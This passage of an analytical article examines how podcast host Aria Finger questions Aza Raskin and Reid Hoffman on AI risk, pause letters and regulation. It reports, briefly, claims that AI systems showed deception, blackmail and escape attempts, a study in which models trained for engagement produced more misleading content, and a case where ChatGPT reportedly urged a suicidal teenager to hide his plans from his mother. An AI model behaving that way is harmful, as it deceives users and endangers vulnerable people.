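# How Aria Finger questions AI leaders about risk and regulation on Possible

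## The podcast, its two hosts and how the questioning can be judged

Aria Finger is a former nonprofit chief executive who hosts the podcast *Possible* with Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the professional network LinkedIn and an investor in several AI companies. Since 2023 they have interviewed founders, scholars and executives about technology, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Aza Raskin, a technologist who regards the current race to build AI as an existential threat. In other episodes, Finger questions Hoffman about the news. Many of the people she questions have money or authority in AI, so it matters whether she asks them about its dangers and regulation, and how she responds to vague answers.

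### From DoSomething.org to Hoffman's office

Finger graduated in economics and political science from Washington University in St. Louis in 2005 and joined DoSomething.org, a charity that organises volunteer campaigns for teenagers and young adults. According to the biography on her website, she began as an associate in an organisation of six people and worked her way up through business development, marketing and operations. The board made her chief executive in 2015, and she held the post until 2020. *A Young CEO Seizes Opportunity to Sell Her Group’s Expertise* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2016) dates her appointment to October. Under her, the charity passed five million members and registered more than 350,000 young people to vote.

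In 2013 she also founded DoSomething Strategic, a consultancy that sold the charity's knowledge of young people to companies including Microsoft and Google. She has therefore worked to win teenagers' attention online herself, which is useful background to her later questions about social media and children.

Her next job was with Hoffman. Her website says she is his chief of staff and works on his business investments, philanthropy and political work. ASU+GSV Summit's *Aria Finger*, a conference speaker's biography, gives the same title and adds his "content efforts". Neither biography is dated, so they don't show whether she still holds the job in late 2026. When she questions Hoffman on the show, her position differs from a journalist's because he has been her employer and his investments have been part of her work.

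### An optimistic show with two formats

*Possible* started in March 2023 with the comedian Trevor Noah as its first guest, according to iiab.live's *Aria Finger*, an old copy of her Wikipedia entry. The show's premise is to imagine a future in which everything goes well for humanity. Reid Hoffman's website describes OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as "another kind of guest" on the early episodes, and it wrote a hopeful story to go with each interview. The show is still running, and Podstatus' *Possible* (2026), a podcast tracker's page, lists 171 episodes, the newest from 25 November 2026.

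Episodes come in two main formats. In guest interviews, both hosts usually question a visitor for about an hour. In shorter episodes called Reid Riffs, released between the interviews, "Aria interviews her co-host Reid" on his latest views, according to the *Possible* feed (Hoffman, 2023).

The format names don't reliably indicate who is asking the questions, though. Hoffman alone interviewed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in an episode of 5 June 2026, and the digital artist Beeple a month earlier. Three Reid Riffs episodes in January 2026 were one-to-one talks between Hoffman and the AI engineer Parth Patil. The feed sometimes carries other people's podcasts too. None of this is evidence about Finger's questioning. According to that feed and the episode notes on Podfriend's *Possible* page, 23 episodes came out between 7 January and 5 June 2026, and Finger took part in 16. Five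 of those were guest interviews and the other eleven were conversations with Hoffman, so the person she questioned most often in that period was her own co-host.

Guest interviews end with a rapid-fire round of short questions, which the hosts share. With Raskin, Hoffman asked for a film, song or book that fills him with optimism and for signs of progress outside technology, while Finger asked what question he wished people would ask him more often. After this round, Finger asks the question that always comes last on the show: what could people achieve within 15 years "if everything breaks humanity's way", and which first step would lead there? In the January 2026 interview with Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, the rapid-fire round began about eight minutes before the end of a 79-minute episode.

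It would be unfair to mark Finger down for asking a hopeful question that the format requires. The premise also doesn't mean that the show avoids danger, since its notes for spring 2026 include an episode on AI and security breaches and another on research in which AI models kept escalating to nuclear war in simulated crises. But the premise does affect what gets discussed by default, because guests are invited to talk about the best case, while somebody has to deliberately choose to bring up the worst.

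### Hoffman's interests in AI

Hoffman answers questions on *Possible* as well as asking them, including questions about which rules governments should impose on AI companies. He has had a stake in many of those companies.

OpenAI is the oldest of them. Hoffman had invested in and advised the company since its founding in 2015, Malay Mail (2023) reported. He left its board in March 2023, the same month the podcast began with OpenAI's model as a featured guest. He said he was leaving to avoid conflicts of interest. Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, was funding companies that bought OpenAI's tools, and he had co-founded a firm working on similar technology. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had insisted that he go.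 Hoffman kept his investment after leaving the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'*, still described him as an investor in OpenAI and in its rival Anthropic.

The firm with similar technology was Inflection AI, which Hoffman founded with Mustafa Suleyman in 2022 (Kachwala, 2026). It makes the chatbot Pi, which the podcast's feed lists with GPT-4 as a tool used in the episodes. Fortune's 2025 profile *Reid Hoffman* also mentions Manas AI, a drug-discovery company Hoffman had co-founded by then. The Anthropic stake came to notice in October 2025, when Hoffman said Greylock had invested.

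Hoffman has been a Microsoft director since 2017, the year after the company bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) records that he told the company on 2 June 2026 that he would not stand for re-election, and that the decision was not due to any disagreement with management. In a video quoted in Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026), he said he wanted to return to "founder mode" at Manas. He keeps his seat until the annual meeting, which Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists for 8 December. Bishop's *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026) confirms the December departure, citing the company's proxy statement. Every episode of *Possible* up to the end of November 2026 therefore falls within his time as a Microsoft director, including the one in which he interviewed Microsoft's chief executive.

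Fortune (2023) judged that overlapping roles like Hoffman's "may flout corporate governance principles" but are not illegal. For listeners, the more practical concern is that a rule on disclosure, liability or the release of new models would cost some of these companies money and might help others, and Hoffman stands to gain or lose with them. The overlap has already appeared outside the podcast, in his public comments on Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 he called the company "one of the good guys" during its quarrel with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. In June 2026 he attacked a US export control order that had cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. He called the government's approach "autocratic willy-nilly", but acknowledged that the order might have a real cybersecurity reason.

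He may have been right both times. An interest does not make an answer false, and Hoffman does little to hide his. *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, a page from Masters of Scale, the media company he helped to build, lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Manas together. Supporting regulation does not prove that a speaker is disinterested either. Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was steering the rules to suit itself. But a stake does change what a good interviewer would ask next. If Hoffman proposes or opposes a rule, the obvious question is how it would affect the companies he has backed, and Finger is the person best placed to ask it on *Possible*.

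### Four tests for an interviewer

Whether an interview is "tough" is partly a matter of taste, but four narrower questions are easier to check against a transcript. The example exchanges here are all invented.

One test of Finger's questioning is whether she raises a risk herself, before the guest or Hoffman mentions it. In an invented example, she would pass if a founder praised his AI tutor and she asked what happens to a child who stops talking to her teachers. The test means more when the guest runs an AI company and may not welcome the question. Asking a well-known critic of AI about its dangers takes no nerve, because he is there to discuss them.

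Finger's questioning can be judged by whether she asks follow-up questions, in which she responds to the answer just given by asking for a reason, a limit, evidence or a commitment. For example, if a chief executive said that her company tests every model before release, Finger could ask what test result would make the executive cancel a release. Moving to the next topic does not count as a follow-up, and neither does agreeing warmly and adding an anecdote, even if it improves the conversation.

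A stricter test is whether Finger asks for evidence or a commitment, since a follow-up may seek only a reason or a clarification. An opening question can also pass. In another invented example, an investor predicts that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and Finger asks whether he will publish the headcount of his own companies every year. The answer gives other people something to check later, which even a thoughtful explanation usually doesn't.

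Finger's questioning of her co-host, Reid Hoffman, can be judged by comparing it with how she questions guests. In an invented Reid Riffs episode, Hoffman says a disclosure law would crush small companies, and Finger challenges him by asking whether he would think so if he owned no shares in large ones. If she lets such claims pass from both Hoffman and guests, that shows a gentle style rather than favouritism. It would be stronger evidence of favouritism if she pressed a critic to say exactly what he wanted and then accepted a vague answer from Hoffman on the same subject.

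An interviewer can pass all four tests in a pleasant tone, and hostility doesn't help, since an aggressive interviewer can still fail by making speeches. The tests also don't account for the value of open, sympathetic questions, which sometimes draw franker answers than pointed ones, so the answer has to be read along with the question.

### What the record can support

The best evidence for judging the questioning is a full transcript that names the speakers. The podcast's feed directs listeners to its website for these transcripts. Raskin works with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, which reissued his interview on its own podcast on 5 February 2026 and published the transcript (Center for Humane Technology, *FEED DROP*, 2026).

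Even that text has errors. It has Finger comparing a moment in AI to "the open hire moment", where she must have said Oppenheimer, and Hoffman discussing a "60% distinction of humanity", meaning extinction. At the end, Raskin's goodbye to his hosts runs straight into the sign-off he recorded for the Center's own listeners. Readers can correct such mistakes from context, but wrong speaker labels are harder to spot, and they are a known problem in transcripts that software makes from audio alone. Masters of Scale's *Designing AI for people and the planet*, from another show that Hoffman founded, carries a warning that its transcripts are automatic and not fully corrected. On a show with two hosts, one wrong label can attribute Hoffman's question to Finger, or hers to someone else. If a finding depends on a single line in a machine transcript, the surrounding text must confirm who is speaking,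 for instance because the guest replies to Finger by name.

Show notes are much weaker evidence. The notes for the Raskin episode, Possible's *Our AI blindspot* (2025), show that Finger and Hoffman both took part and that the talk covered AI systems competing for people's attention, but they do not attribute any questions. The notes for the Masad interview advertise "harder questions about jobs, fear, regulation", which might mean three follow-ups from Finger or one remark from the guest. Another set of notes describes the two hosts as "debating" AI in manufacturing, but this is publicity copy and does not prove that Finger disagreed with Hoffman.

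It is also hard to tell from Finger's questions what she wanted to find out, because she does not make the show alone. The Webby Awards entry for *Possible*'s episode with the business scholar Ethan Mollick credits a showrunner, an executive producer who was also the editor, and two more producers. Any of them may have drafted a question that she reads out, or cut one. The hosts also divide the work between them. As the rapid-fire round with Raskin begins, Finger tells Hoffman, "Reid, I think your question is the first", evidently following a plan. She may therefore leave a subject alone because they had agreed that Hoffman would take it.

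The presence of a question is therefore better evidence than its absence. The transcript can show that Finger asked a guest for proof, though someone else may have thought of the question. If a guest makes a large claim and the conversation moves on, it is fair to criticize the episode because listeners never heard the claim tested. It is much less certain that Finger deserves the criticism, since she may have asked about the claim in an exchange that was edited out.

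## Aza Raskin on the dangers of AI and a pause

Aza Raskin helped invent infinite scroll, the design that keeps loading new posts so that users never reach the bottom of the page. He made it before social media, and concludes from the experience that "incentives eat intentions", meaning that an inventor has a short time to shape how people will use an invention before commercial pressure takes over. He works with the Center for Humane Technology and is co-founder and chief executive of the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to decode animal communication. His first appearance on Possible was about that project. In his second, a 67-minute interview released on 19 November 2025, he talked about what technology does to people.

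Because Raskin is a known critic of AI, Finger's follow-up questions reveal more than her choice of subject.

### Advertising, engagement and Twitter

Hoffman opened by asking Raskin to explain his view that technology's power to serve people is also a power to exploit them. Raskin told a story about an isolated community in the Amazon that received phones and Starlink internet. Within about a month, he said, people had stopped hunting and were beginning to starve. Neither host asked where the story came from. Finger found it "very similar" to a line from *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which Raskin appeared: if you're not paying for the product, you are the product. She asked him to elaborate.

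He answered that social media companies make their money by changing what users do, and that products designed to get reactions make people more reactive. This time Finger followed up, pointing out that Raskin uses Gmail, which also carries advertising. She asked whether Facebook would be just as harmful if it dropped its adverts and charged $20 a month, and whether the fault was in the business model or in social media itself.

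It was a good question because it made Raskin say whether he believed that paying would help, as the slogan about paying for the product implies. He disagreed, replying that advertising is only one version of the problem. He blamed the engagement-based business model, which rewards a company for its users' time and attention. His example was Netflix, a subscription service whose former chief executive, Reed Hastings, named sleep as its main competitor. Raskin added that with AI, companies would move on to a "race for intimacy", competing for the closest relationships in a person's life.

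Finger got Raskin to make a more exact claim than the one he started with, but he never came back to Gmail. Perhaps he thinks it harmless because Google gains little from keeping people in their inboxes, but then he needs some way to tell a product that people use a lot from one that exploits them. Hoffman came closer to asking for this when he asked why social media was worse than television and what changes would make engagement good for people.

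Finger answered the television question before Raskin could. She said she could open Twitter and find that half an hour had passed, which never happened to her with television. Six months earlier she had switched from a feed of accounts she had chosen to the "For You" tab, where the company's software picks the posts, and she had been unable to control her use since. She found this embarrassing because she thinks of herself as disciplined. She also said that Twitter made her happy, and that she didn't want to live in a "nanny state" where others decide that she lacks the discipline to use it.

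Raskin used the story to argue that the fight for Finger's attention wasn't fair, because tens of thousands of engineers and some of the world's largest supercomputers were competing for it. He compared technology companies to doctors and lawyers, who also know more than the people they serve but have a legal duty to act in their interest. He then suggested slowing down the pages of the most harmful social networks by a few hundred milliseconds, with a new democratic body deciding which networks deserved the delay. This would penalise companies while leaving users free, so it partly addresses Finger's worry about a nanny state. Finger changed the subject to AI without raising the questions of who would choose the body's members or whether she would accept a slower Twitter herself.

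### The pause exchange, turn by turn

Finger raised the pause herself, telling Raskin that a group had released "another AI pause letter" a few weeks earlier and that she and Hoffman had already discussed it on the show. She asked whether he agreed that it was time for a pause or had "a different point of view".

Raskin did not mention the letter in his reply. He argued that progress in AI may be inevitable but the way companies release it is not. He said they were deploying a technology that nobody fully understands or controls, faster than any before it and "under the maximum incentives to cut corners on safety". Everyone was competing, he said, because the prize was control of the world economy. He argued that people who say America must beat China imagine a race towards a controllable weapon, when nobody has shown that they can control AI. He concluded that the competitors needed a new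 way to coordinate.

He also said that AI systems had already shown deception, blackmail and attempts to escape. He gave no examples, and Finger didn't ask whether these had happened in staged tests or in ordinary use.

Finger asked Raskin, "So needless to say, you are for the pause?" It was fair to seek a yes or no after a long answer, although by saying "needless to say" she assumed the answer was yes. Raskin resisted, calling her summary a "dimensionality reduction", meaning that it reduced a complicated position to a single scale. He said the issue was "not about pausing or not pausing". In his view, people had to see the danger clearly and then coordinate to develop AI differently, because they still wanted its benefits.

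His objection is reasonable, since someone can want stricter conditions on AI development without wanting it to stop. But "develop differently" could mean anything from shared safety tests to an international treaty, and Raskin had now answered twice without saying whether he supported the letter or what he wanted in its place. The natural next questions were who would have to agree, what they would stop doing, and how each company or government would check that the others were keeping their word. The last question matters most for Raskin's argument because, if fear of rivals drives the race, a promise to slow down means little unless the rivals can verify it.

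Finger said "Mm-hmm" and turned to her co-host, saying, "And Reid, I think you have a slightly different take on this." She had reason to think so, because in a Reid Riffs episode of 5 November, Hoffman had responded to the new calls for a pause and argued that safety and progress must advance together, according to the show notes on his feed. The notes don't quote Finger's side of that conversation.

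Hoffman called pause letters "frankly dumb". He accepted that the danger Raskin described had a probability above zero. But he argued that people divide into groups and compete, and that a pause letter slows only those who share its authors' concern for humanity. Everyone else carries on, so the people who care least end up designing the technology. He said this applied to some people in the American technology industry as well as to China. He favoured better control over AI but thought complete control was impossible. He wanted critics to offer proposals of the form "If we did X, it would change the probability landscape".

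Hoffman also rejected a 60% estimate of the chance of human extinction, which he associated with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said the only threat he would rate that high was a massive asteroid on a direct course for Earth. He did not explain why he found the number absurd, and he gave no estimate of his own beyond "above zero".

Finger did not challenge any of this. She could have asked Hoffman for his own probability, or for an X that he would support. Both men think it is useless for one company to slow down alone. Their real disagreement is over whether AI developers would ever slow down together, and she could have asked Hoffman why he was so sure they would not. She also did not ask how a halt would affect the AI companies he had invested in. She treated the two men alike here, passing on Raskin's vague answer and then accepting Hoffman's confident one.

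### What the autumn 2025 letter demands

Finger did not name the letter, but judging by the timing, she probably meant the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement now has more than 71,000 signatures.

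The demand is a single sentence. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. (The institute now dates that page to March 2026, five months after the launch.)

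"Pause" is a poor description of this prohibition. The prohibition covers only superintelligence, whereas Finger spoke of concern about "the development of AI", and the statement's preamble welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity. It also has no time limit, so it would never end if scientists never reached agreement. The word is apt in one respect, because the signatories describe how the prohibition could be lifted.

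Finger was not alone in using an imprecise term for the statement, and even its supporters disagree about what to call it. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was "not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023", but a call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used "moratorium" in its headline. "Conditional prohibition" would be more accurate than any of these terms.

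Finger called the statement a pause letter, which made it easier for Hoffman to repeat an objection he had made to a different demand. In 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause, he argued that bad actors would ignore it and leave the good ones behind, according to City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’*. This objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against a prohibition, because a law also binds companies that don't care about the reasons for it. Hoffman could still have said that other countries would refuse to join or would cheat, and the signatories don't explain who would enforce the ban. But that would have moved the discussion to enforcement and verification, where it needed to go.

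She also missed the chance to ask Hoffman why two people whose cause he respected had signed something "dumb", a question that would have been polite and hard to dodge. He had just said that he had no objection to people rallying around better control over AI, and he named Russell and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio as champions of that cause. Hardin lists both among the signatories, along with Hinton.

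### Raskin's figures from "Moloch's Bargain"

Finger began a new question after Hoffman's reply, but let Raskin speak when she noticed he wanted to respond. Raskin described a recent paper in which researchers made AIs compete for likes, sales and engagement, with explicit instructions to be safe and ethical and not to lie. He said the AIs soon found that an 8% rise in engagement required 188% more disinformation and an increase in polarization of "like 15%", though he couldn't remember the last figure exactly.

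The paper is *Moloch's Bargain*, by the Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025). They had two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. The models based the posts on real news articles. Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters, who compared two posts at a time and chose one to "like". The researchers then trained each model on the posts that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, each model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

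Raskin's main numbers are real, but they come from one model trained with one method. After text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, 7.5 points above an even split. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, so more than 95% still contained none. The paper's third figure, 16.3%, is the increase in posts encouraging unsafe or illegal behaviour, from 1.60% to 1.86%. It does not measure polarization.

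"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The researchers asked another model, GPT-4o, whether a post included any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source article. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78. Such errors matter, but "disinformation" suggests something more deliberate. The instructions were also narrower than Raskin remembered. The researchers told the model to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", but did not tell it to be safe or ethical.

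The larger problem is Raskin's claim that the AIs "had to" spread disinformation to win. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, built from demographic details such as age and income instead of short biographies. Their results for social media posts follow.

| Model and training | Biographical audience: gain in win rate | Posts with unsupported numbers | Demographic audience: gain in win rate | Posts with unsupported numbers |
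|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts only | +5.4 points | 1.66% → 3.97% | +2.4 points | 2.70% → 2.38% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% | +5.7 points | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama, preferred posts only | +2.8 points | 7.78% → 6.64% | +5.1 points | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% | +5.8 points | 5.86% → 5.66% |

The trained models became more popular in all eight cases, but unsupported numbers became more common in only three. In the other five, unsupported numbers became rarer, sometimes only slightly.

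The paper still partly supports Raskin's wider worry. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased, on average, with both audiences. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, which suggests that success with simulated customers can carry over to real ones. But that test didn't cover social media or measure honesty. None of this shows that "choice is getting squeezed out of the system", as Raskin concluded.

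Neither host questioned the figures. Finger could have done so without knowing the paper in detail, which would have been unreasonable to expect so soon after it appeared. Asking "Were those real users?" would have brought out that the audience was simulated, and asking "Did every model do that?" would have exposed the weakest point in Raskin's account.

### Whether AI mirrors human values

Finger said that Raskin's point "fits perfectly into my next question". Raskin had once called AI a mirror that reflects human values. Finger said she had tried to teach her four-year-old that cheating was wrong, but he replied that it was good because he liked winning. She asked whether AI was really a mirror, had values of its own, or was changing ours. She also asked whether people could set the conditions for AI systems to pursue values that are good for society.

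This held Raskin to his own words and exposed a tension in his position. A mirror adds nothing, yet he had just argued that competition makes AI systems worse than the people who build them. He revised the metaphor, saying that AI was also an amplifier and "like a vampire" in that its bite changes people, who then act differently. He most feared Moloch, his name for the "God of unhealthy competition". He added that people lack a word for the ethics of a whole ecosystem. One company may behave responsibly while the combined effect of everyone's AI systems is harmful.

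Raskin said much less about whether anyone could set better conditions. He said that capitalism has always had guardrails and that AI would need them too. Finger did not ask which ones. She passed the mirror question to Hoffman, who agreed that technology changes people but did not share Raskin's alarm. Raskin named some of the laws he wanted only later in the interview.

### Raskin's view of his hosts

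Raskin recorded a new introduction for the Center for Humane Technology's reissue of the interview. He said neither Hoffman nor Finger "seemed to see the inherent risk" of optimizing for attention and engagement the way he and his colleague Tristan Harris do. He also praised the conversation, saying they had taken it slowly, tried to get to each other's basic assumptions and talked in good faith. He said he had found "a lot of common ground" with Hoffman and Finger on solutions.

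The criticism is understandable in Hoffman's case, because he had defended using game-like features to keep people engaged when the results are productive. It is only partly fair to Finger. She described losing control of her Twitter use much as Raskin might have, and her question about Gmail and a paid Facebook led him to say exactly where he thought the risk lay. But she blamed her own lack of discipline and decided to give up Twitter, whereas Raskin wanted to change the company's incentives. Good faith also has a drawback when it means accepting a friend's figures. Raskin introduced both hosts as "my friends", and the friendly tone may help explain why he could speak so frankly about his fears without having to say how the coordination he proposed would work.

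## Questions to Raskin and Hoffman on regulation, children and disclosure

The second half of the interview moved from the race between AI companies to chatbots, children and particular laws. Raskin and Hoffman now answered each other directly, and Raskin did more of the challenging than Finger did.

### Suicide and the missing figures

When Finger asked Hoffman whether AI reflects human values, he said that children were the area where he was most sympathetic to strict rules on technology. He then brought up suicide himself. According to him, most critics say that AI is causing suicides, but he "wouldn't be surprised" if good academic work showed that it had prevented more than it had caused, because developers train chatbots to be supportive and a depressed person can talk to one at 11 at night. He allowed that there might be failures, especially among developers who don't care about safety.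 He compared AI to a vaccine that harms five people in a million while 5,000 others stay alive because of it.

Hoffman's wording made it fairly clear that he was guessing. His figures of five and 5,000 were illustrations, and nobody in the conversation had a real number for chatbots. People accept a vaccine's side effects, by contrast, because researchers have measured them in trials and keep counting them afterwards. Even a favourable total for chatbots would not settle whether companies could have prevented the deaths that did occur, and companies would still have to fix dangerous faults. A 2026 webinar from the think tank Brookings, *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue*, also discussed chatbots in terms of public health, but as the basis for a framework to regulate them.

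Raskin replied that only the companies could know how many suicides their products had prevented or caused, and that they had good reason not to find out because looking creates liability. He said companies had dismantled many of their trust and safety teams, the staff who look for harm on a platform, after executives such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had to answer for those teams' findings in testimony. He wanted "some real serious transparency laws", and Hoffman said they agreed "1000%".

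This was the best challenge to Hoffman in the interview, although Raskin overstated what the companies know. Chat logs can show how many users mention suicide and what the chatbot told them, but not who died later or who would have died without the conversation. To test Hoffman's guess, researchers would need to link logs to health records, or compare similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot. A law that only made companies publish their own totals wouldn't be enough to test it.

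The two men also meant different things by transparency. Hoffman wanted companies to answer a set list of questions, perhaps only to the government at first. Raskin wanted independent researchers to have access, which Hoffman's proposal would not require, and warned that companies could make a problem look big or small if they chose how to frame the questions.

Raskin then disclosed that his own group had served as expert witnesses in some of the lawsuits over suicides against OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. He described the case of Adam Raine, a boy who took his own life after confiding in ChatGPT. Raskin said that when Raine thought of letting his mother discover his plan, ChatGPT told him not to and said that it alone understood him. Raskin blamed this on the engagement-based business model, under which the product loses the time users spend with other people,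 and did not accuse OpenAI's chief executive of wanting it.

Hoffman objected only to that last step, saying that OpenAI didn't yet have an engagement business model. Raskin answered that more users raise OpenAI's valuation, that the higher valuation pays for talent and chips, and that these produce better models, which attract more users. Hoffman conceded that engagement adds to the value of the company's equity. He was an investor in OpenAI, but neither he nor Finger mentioned this at this point.

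Finger said that technology is not inherently good or bad and that its design matters. She told a story from the early days of LinkedIn, when Hoffman decided to ban for life any user who made advances to women. She then summed up the discussion, saying that Raskin thought the companies were a black box, that Hoffman agreed they needed to be more transparent, and that this was "very much the starting point".

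Finger's summary was accurate but incomplete, because she presented a dispute about deaths as an agreement about disclosure. Hoffman never had to say what evidence would change his mind or which question he would put to OpenAI first. She also did not follow up on Raskin's point about outside researchers, and instead asked Hoffman which institution he would redesign to keep up with technology.

### The Illinois therapy law

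Hoffman's first choice was government, and his second, which he thought more feasible, was medicine. He said that within a few months it would be possible to put a medical assistant on every phone and reach perhaps five billion people, "if we got the liability laws the right way". While making this case, he mentioned that he had co-founded Manas AI, a drug-discovery company. He also attacked an Illinois law against AI therapists as a way to protect people who already hold licences, comparing it to a ban on power looms or a rule that allowed horses and buggies but no cars.

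Finger then asked Raskin which institution he would choose. Raskin said he loved both of Hoffman's answers and saw "almost all upside" in medical AI. Nobody defended the Illinois law, though minutes earlier Raskin had described a chatbot failing a suicidal boy.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals, so AI cannot act as a therapist on its own, according to Slashdot's *An Illinois Bill Banning AI Therapy Has Been Signed Into Law*, a repost of a Mashable report. The professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or interact directly with clients. AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (2025) notes that the act also covers the use of AI for supporting tasks when therapists record sessions.

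Hoffman's summary leaves out what the law permits. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) lists three exemptions: religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help or educational material that does not claim to offer therapy. A chatbot for spiritual support, or even an "astrological adviser", therefore remains legal, according to the same article. Fortune (2025) reported a fine of up to $10,000, compared with up to $15,000 under a similar law in Nevada. The 21st Show's *State lawmakers on the push to ban AI therapy in Illinois*, a radio programme with two of the bill's sponsors, lists Utah as a third state with such a law.

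The law's sponsors worry that AI is dangerous for patients with mental health problems. Raskin had made much of the case for the law earlier in the interview, when he pointed out that doctors and lawyers have a legal duty to the people who depend on them. A therapist's licence gives patients similar protection because a board can revoke it, but a chatbot has no licence to lose. The comparison with looms also fails here, because customers can see whether a machine has made good cloth, while a person in crisis is badly placed to judge advice and may come to harm before anyone else sees the advice.

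Hoffman still had a point about access. Many people who need help at night have no therapist to call, and a licensing rule doesn't provide one. But companies' reactions to the law raise a more awkward objection. Earkick, which makes a chatbot app, adopted the word "therapist" after users put it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches. The company later dropped therapy and medical terms. Fortune quoted a co-founder calling the Illinois law "very muddy" and reported that Earkick had not limited access to the app there. If a company can comply by changing its marketing, users may go on having the same conversations with its chatbot.

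Charley Johnson, who supports the ban in his newsletter *Untangled*, doubts whether its definition of therapy services includes AI companions. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a law aimed at products that claim to offer treatment might not have applied to Raine's conversations with it. Finger could have used his case to press Hoffman on what should replace the law and Raskin on whether it went far enough.

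### One regulation each

Finger then asked her most direct question about regulation: what would each man push through immediately if he ran the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC)? The FTC polices unfair business practices and protects competition in the United States, and the FCC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. She asked Raskin for "one regulation" that would be good for AI.

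He gave her four: liability, whistleblower protections, transparency, and strict limits on engagement-based business models for AI companions for children. He thought the last was so obvious that "we should just do that now". This was the closest he came in the interview to a rule that an agency could draft, but he did not say whether the limit would be, for example, a cap on a child's daily minutes or a ban on designs that discourage a child from logging off. Earlier he had suggested a time limit and then corrected himself, saying that companies should make stronger human relationships part of what they optimize for.

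Hoffman said listeners might be surprised by how much he agreed with Raskin, and put disclosure first. He proposed that the government set questions for the major technology companies, which "must give audited answers". Some answers would be public and others shared only with the government. He compared this to President Biden's executive order on AI, which he praised for requiring companies to have a security plan without making them reveal it. He argued that even a secret plan gives security some priority within a company.

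When Finger asked for a regulation, Hoffman proposed audited disclosure, which is sensible and more specific than anything Raskin had said about coordination. The proposal is incomplete, because Hoffman did not say who would write the questions, who would choose the auditors, or what would happen to a company that gave a false answer. Whether the answers are public matters a great deal to parents. If they are confidential, a regulator might know for years that a chatbot handles suicidal teenagers badly before any family finds out. A question from Finger about suicide data would have shown how much Hoffman was willing to make public.

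Hoffman's second proposal was to protect children. He thought social media and AI companies had mishandled the issue, and suggested requiring them to send reports to parents. He was cautious about going further because families disagree about religion and upbringing, and he trusted most parents over a private company. According to Raskin, Character.AI's people had said they were there to replace "your mom". Hoffman called this sort of thinking "dumbass". However, reports to parents could silence a teenager who is confiding in a chatbot about them and has nobody else to tell. Hoffman admitted that some parents are "suboptimal", but Finger did not ask what a report should contain.

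For his third choice, Hoffman deliberately picked something Raskin would not put at the top of a list. He wanted American values, such as individual freedom and religious tolerance, to set a global standard through technology, and he wanted an industrial policy that used AI and robots to bring manufacturing back to the United States. He conceded that this was "a little bit off" the question. Neither idea is a regulation, but Finger accepted both.

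Because Finger accepted lists, she never learned which rule either man would choose if he could have only one, and a conflict between them went unnoticed. Raskin began his list with liability. Hoffman had just argued for changing liability law so that companies could offer medical advice on every phone, which presumably means reducing their liability when the advice is wrong. These positions can be reconciled, for example by protecting companies that have tested their products and holding those that haven't responsible. But someone still has to ask who pays if the assistant tells a man having a heart attack to take an antacid.

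Raskin finished this part by proposing that social media platforms promote posts that help people estimate the other political side's views correctly. He said Republicans guess that 85 or 90% of Democrats think all police are bad, when the true share is under 10%, and that Democrats make similar mistakes about Republicans. He called his proposal an objective measure that avoids judging whether a post is true. Finger said "I love it" and connected it to Hoffman's fondness for scorecards, where the public would set a target and the company would decide how to meet it. The link was apt, but a scorecard works only if a company that scores badly faces consequences, and she liked the idea partly because it put "the agency in the company's hands".

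### Whether companies can tell who is under 18

When Raskin's list reached limits for children, Finger interrupted with her best practical question. She said that people often dismiss age restrictions because a child can lie, while others say that companies know enough about their users to work out who is a minor. She wanted to check this "for everyone listening", and asked whether a company could tell a user that he was under 18 and could not use Character.AI, or ChatGPT for erotica.

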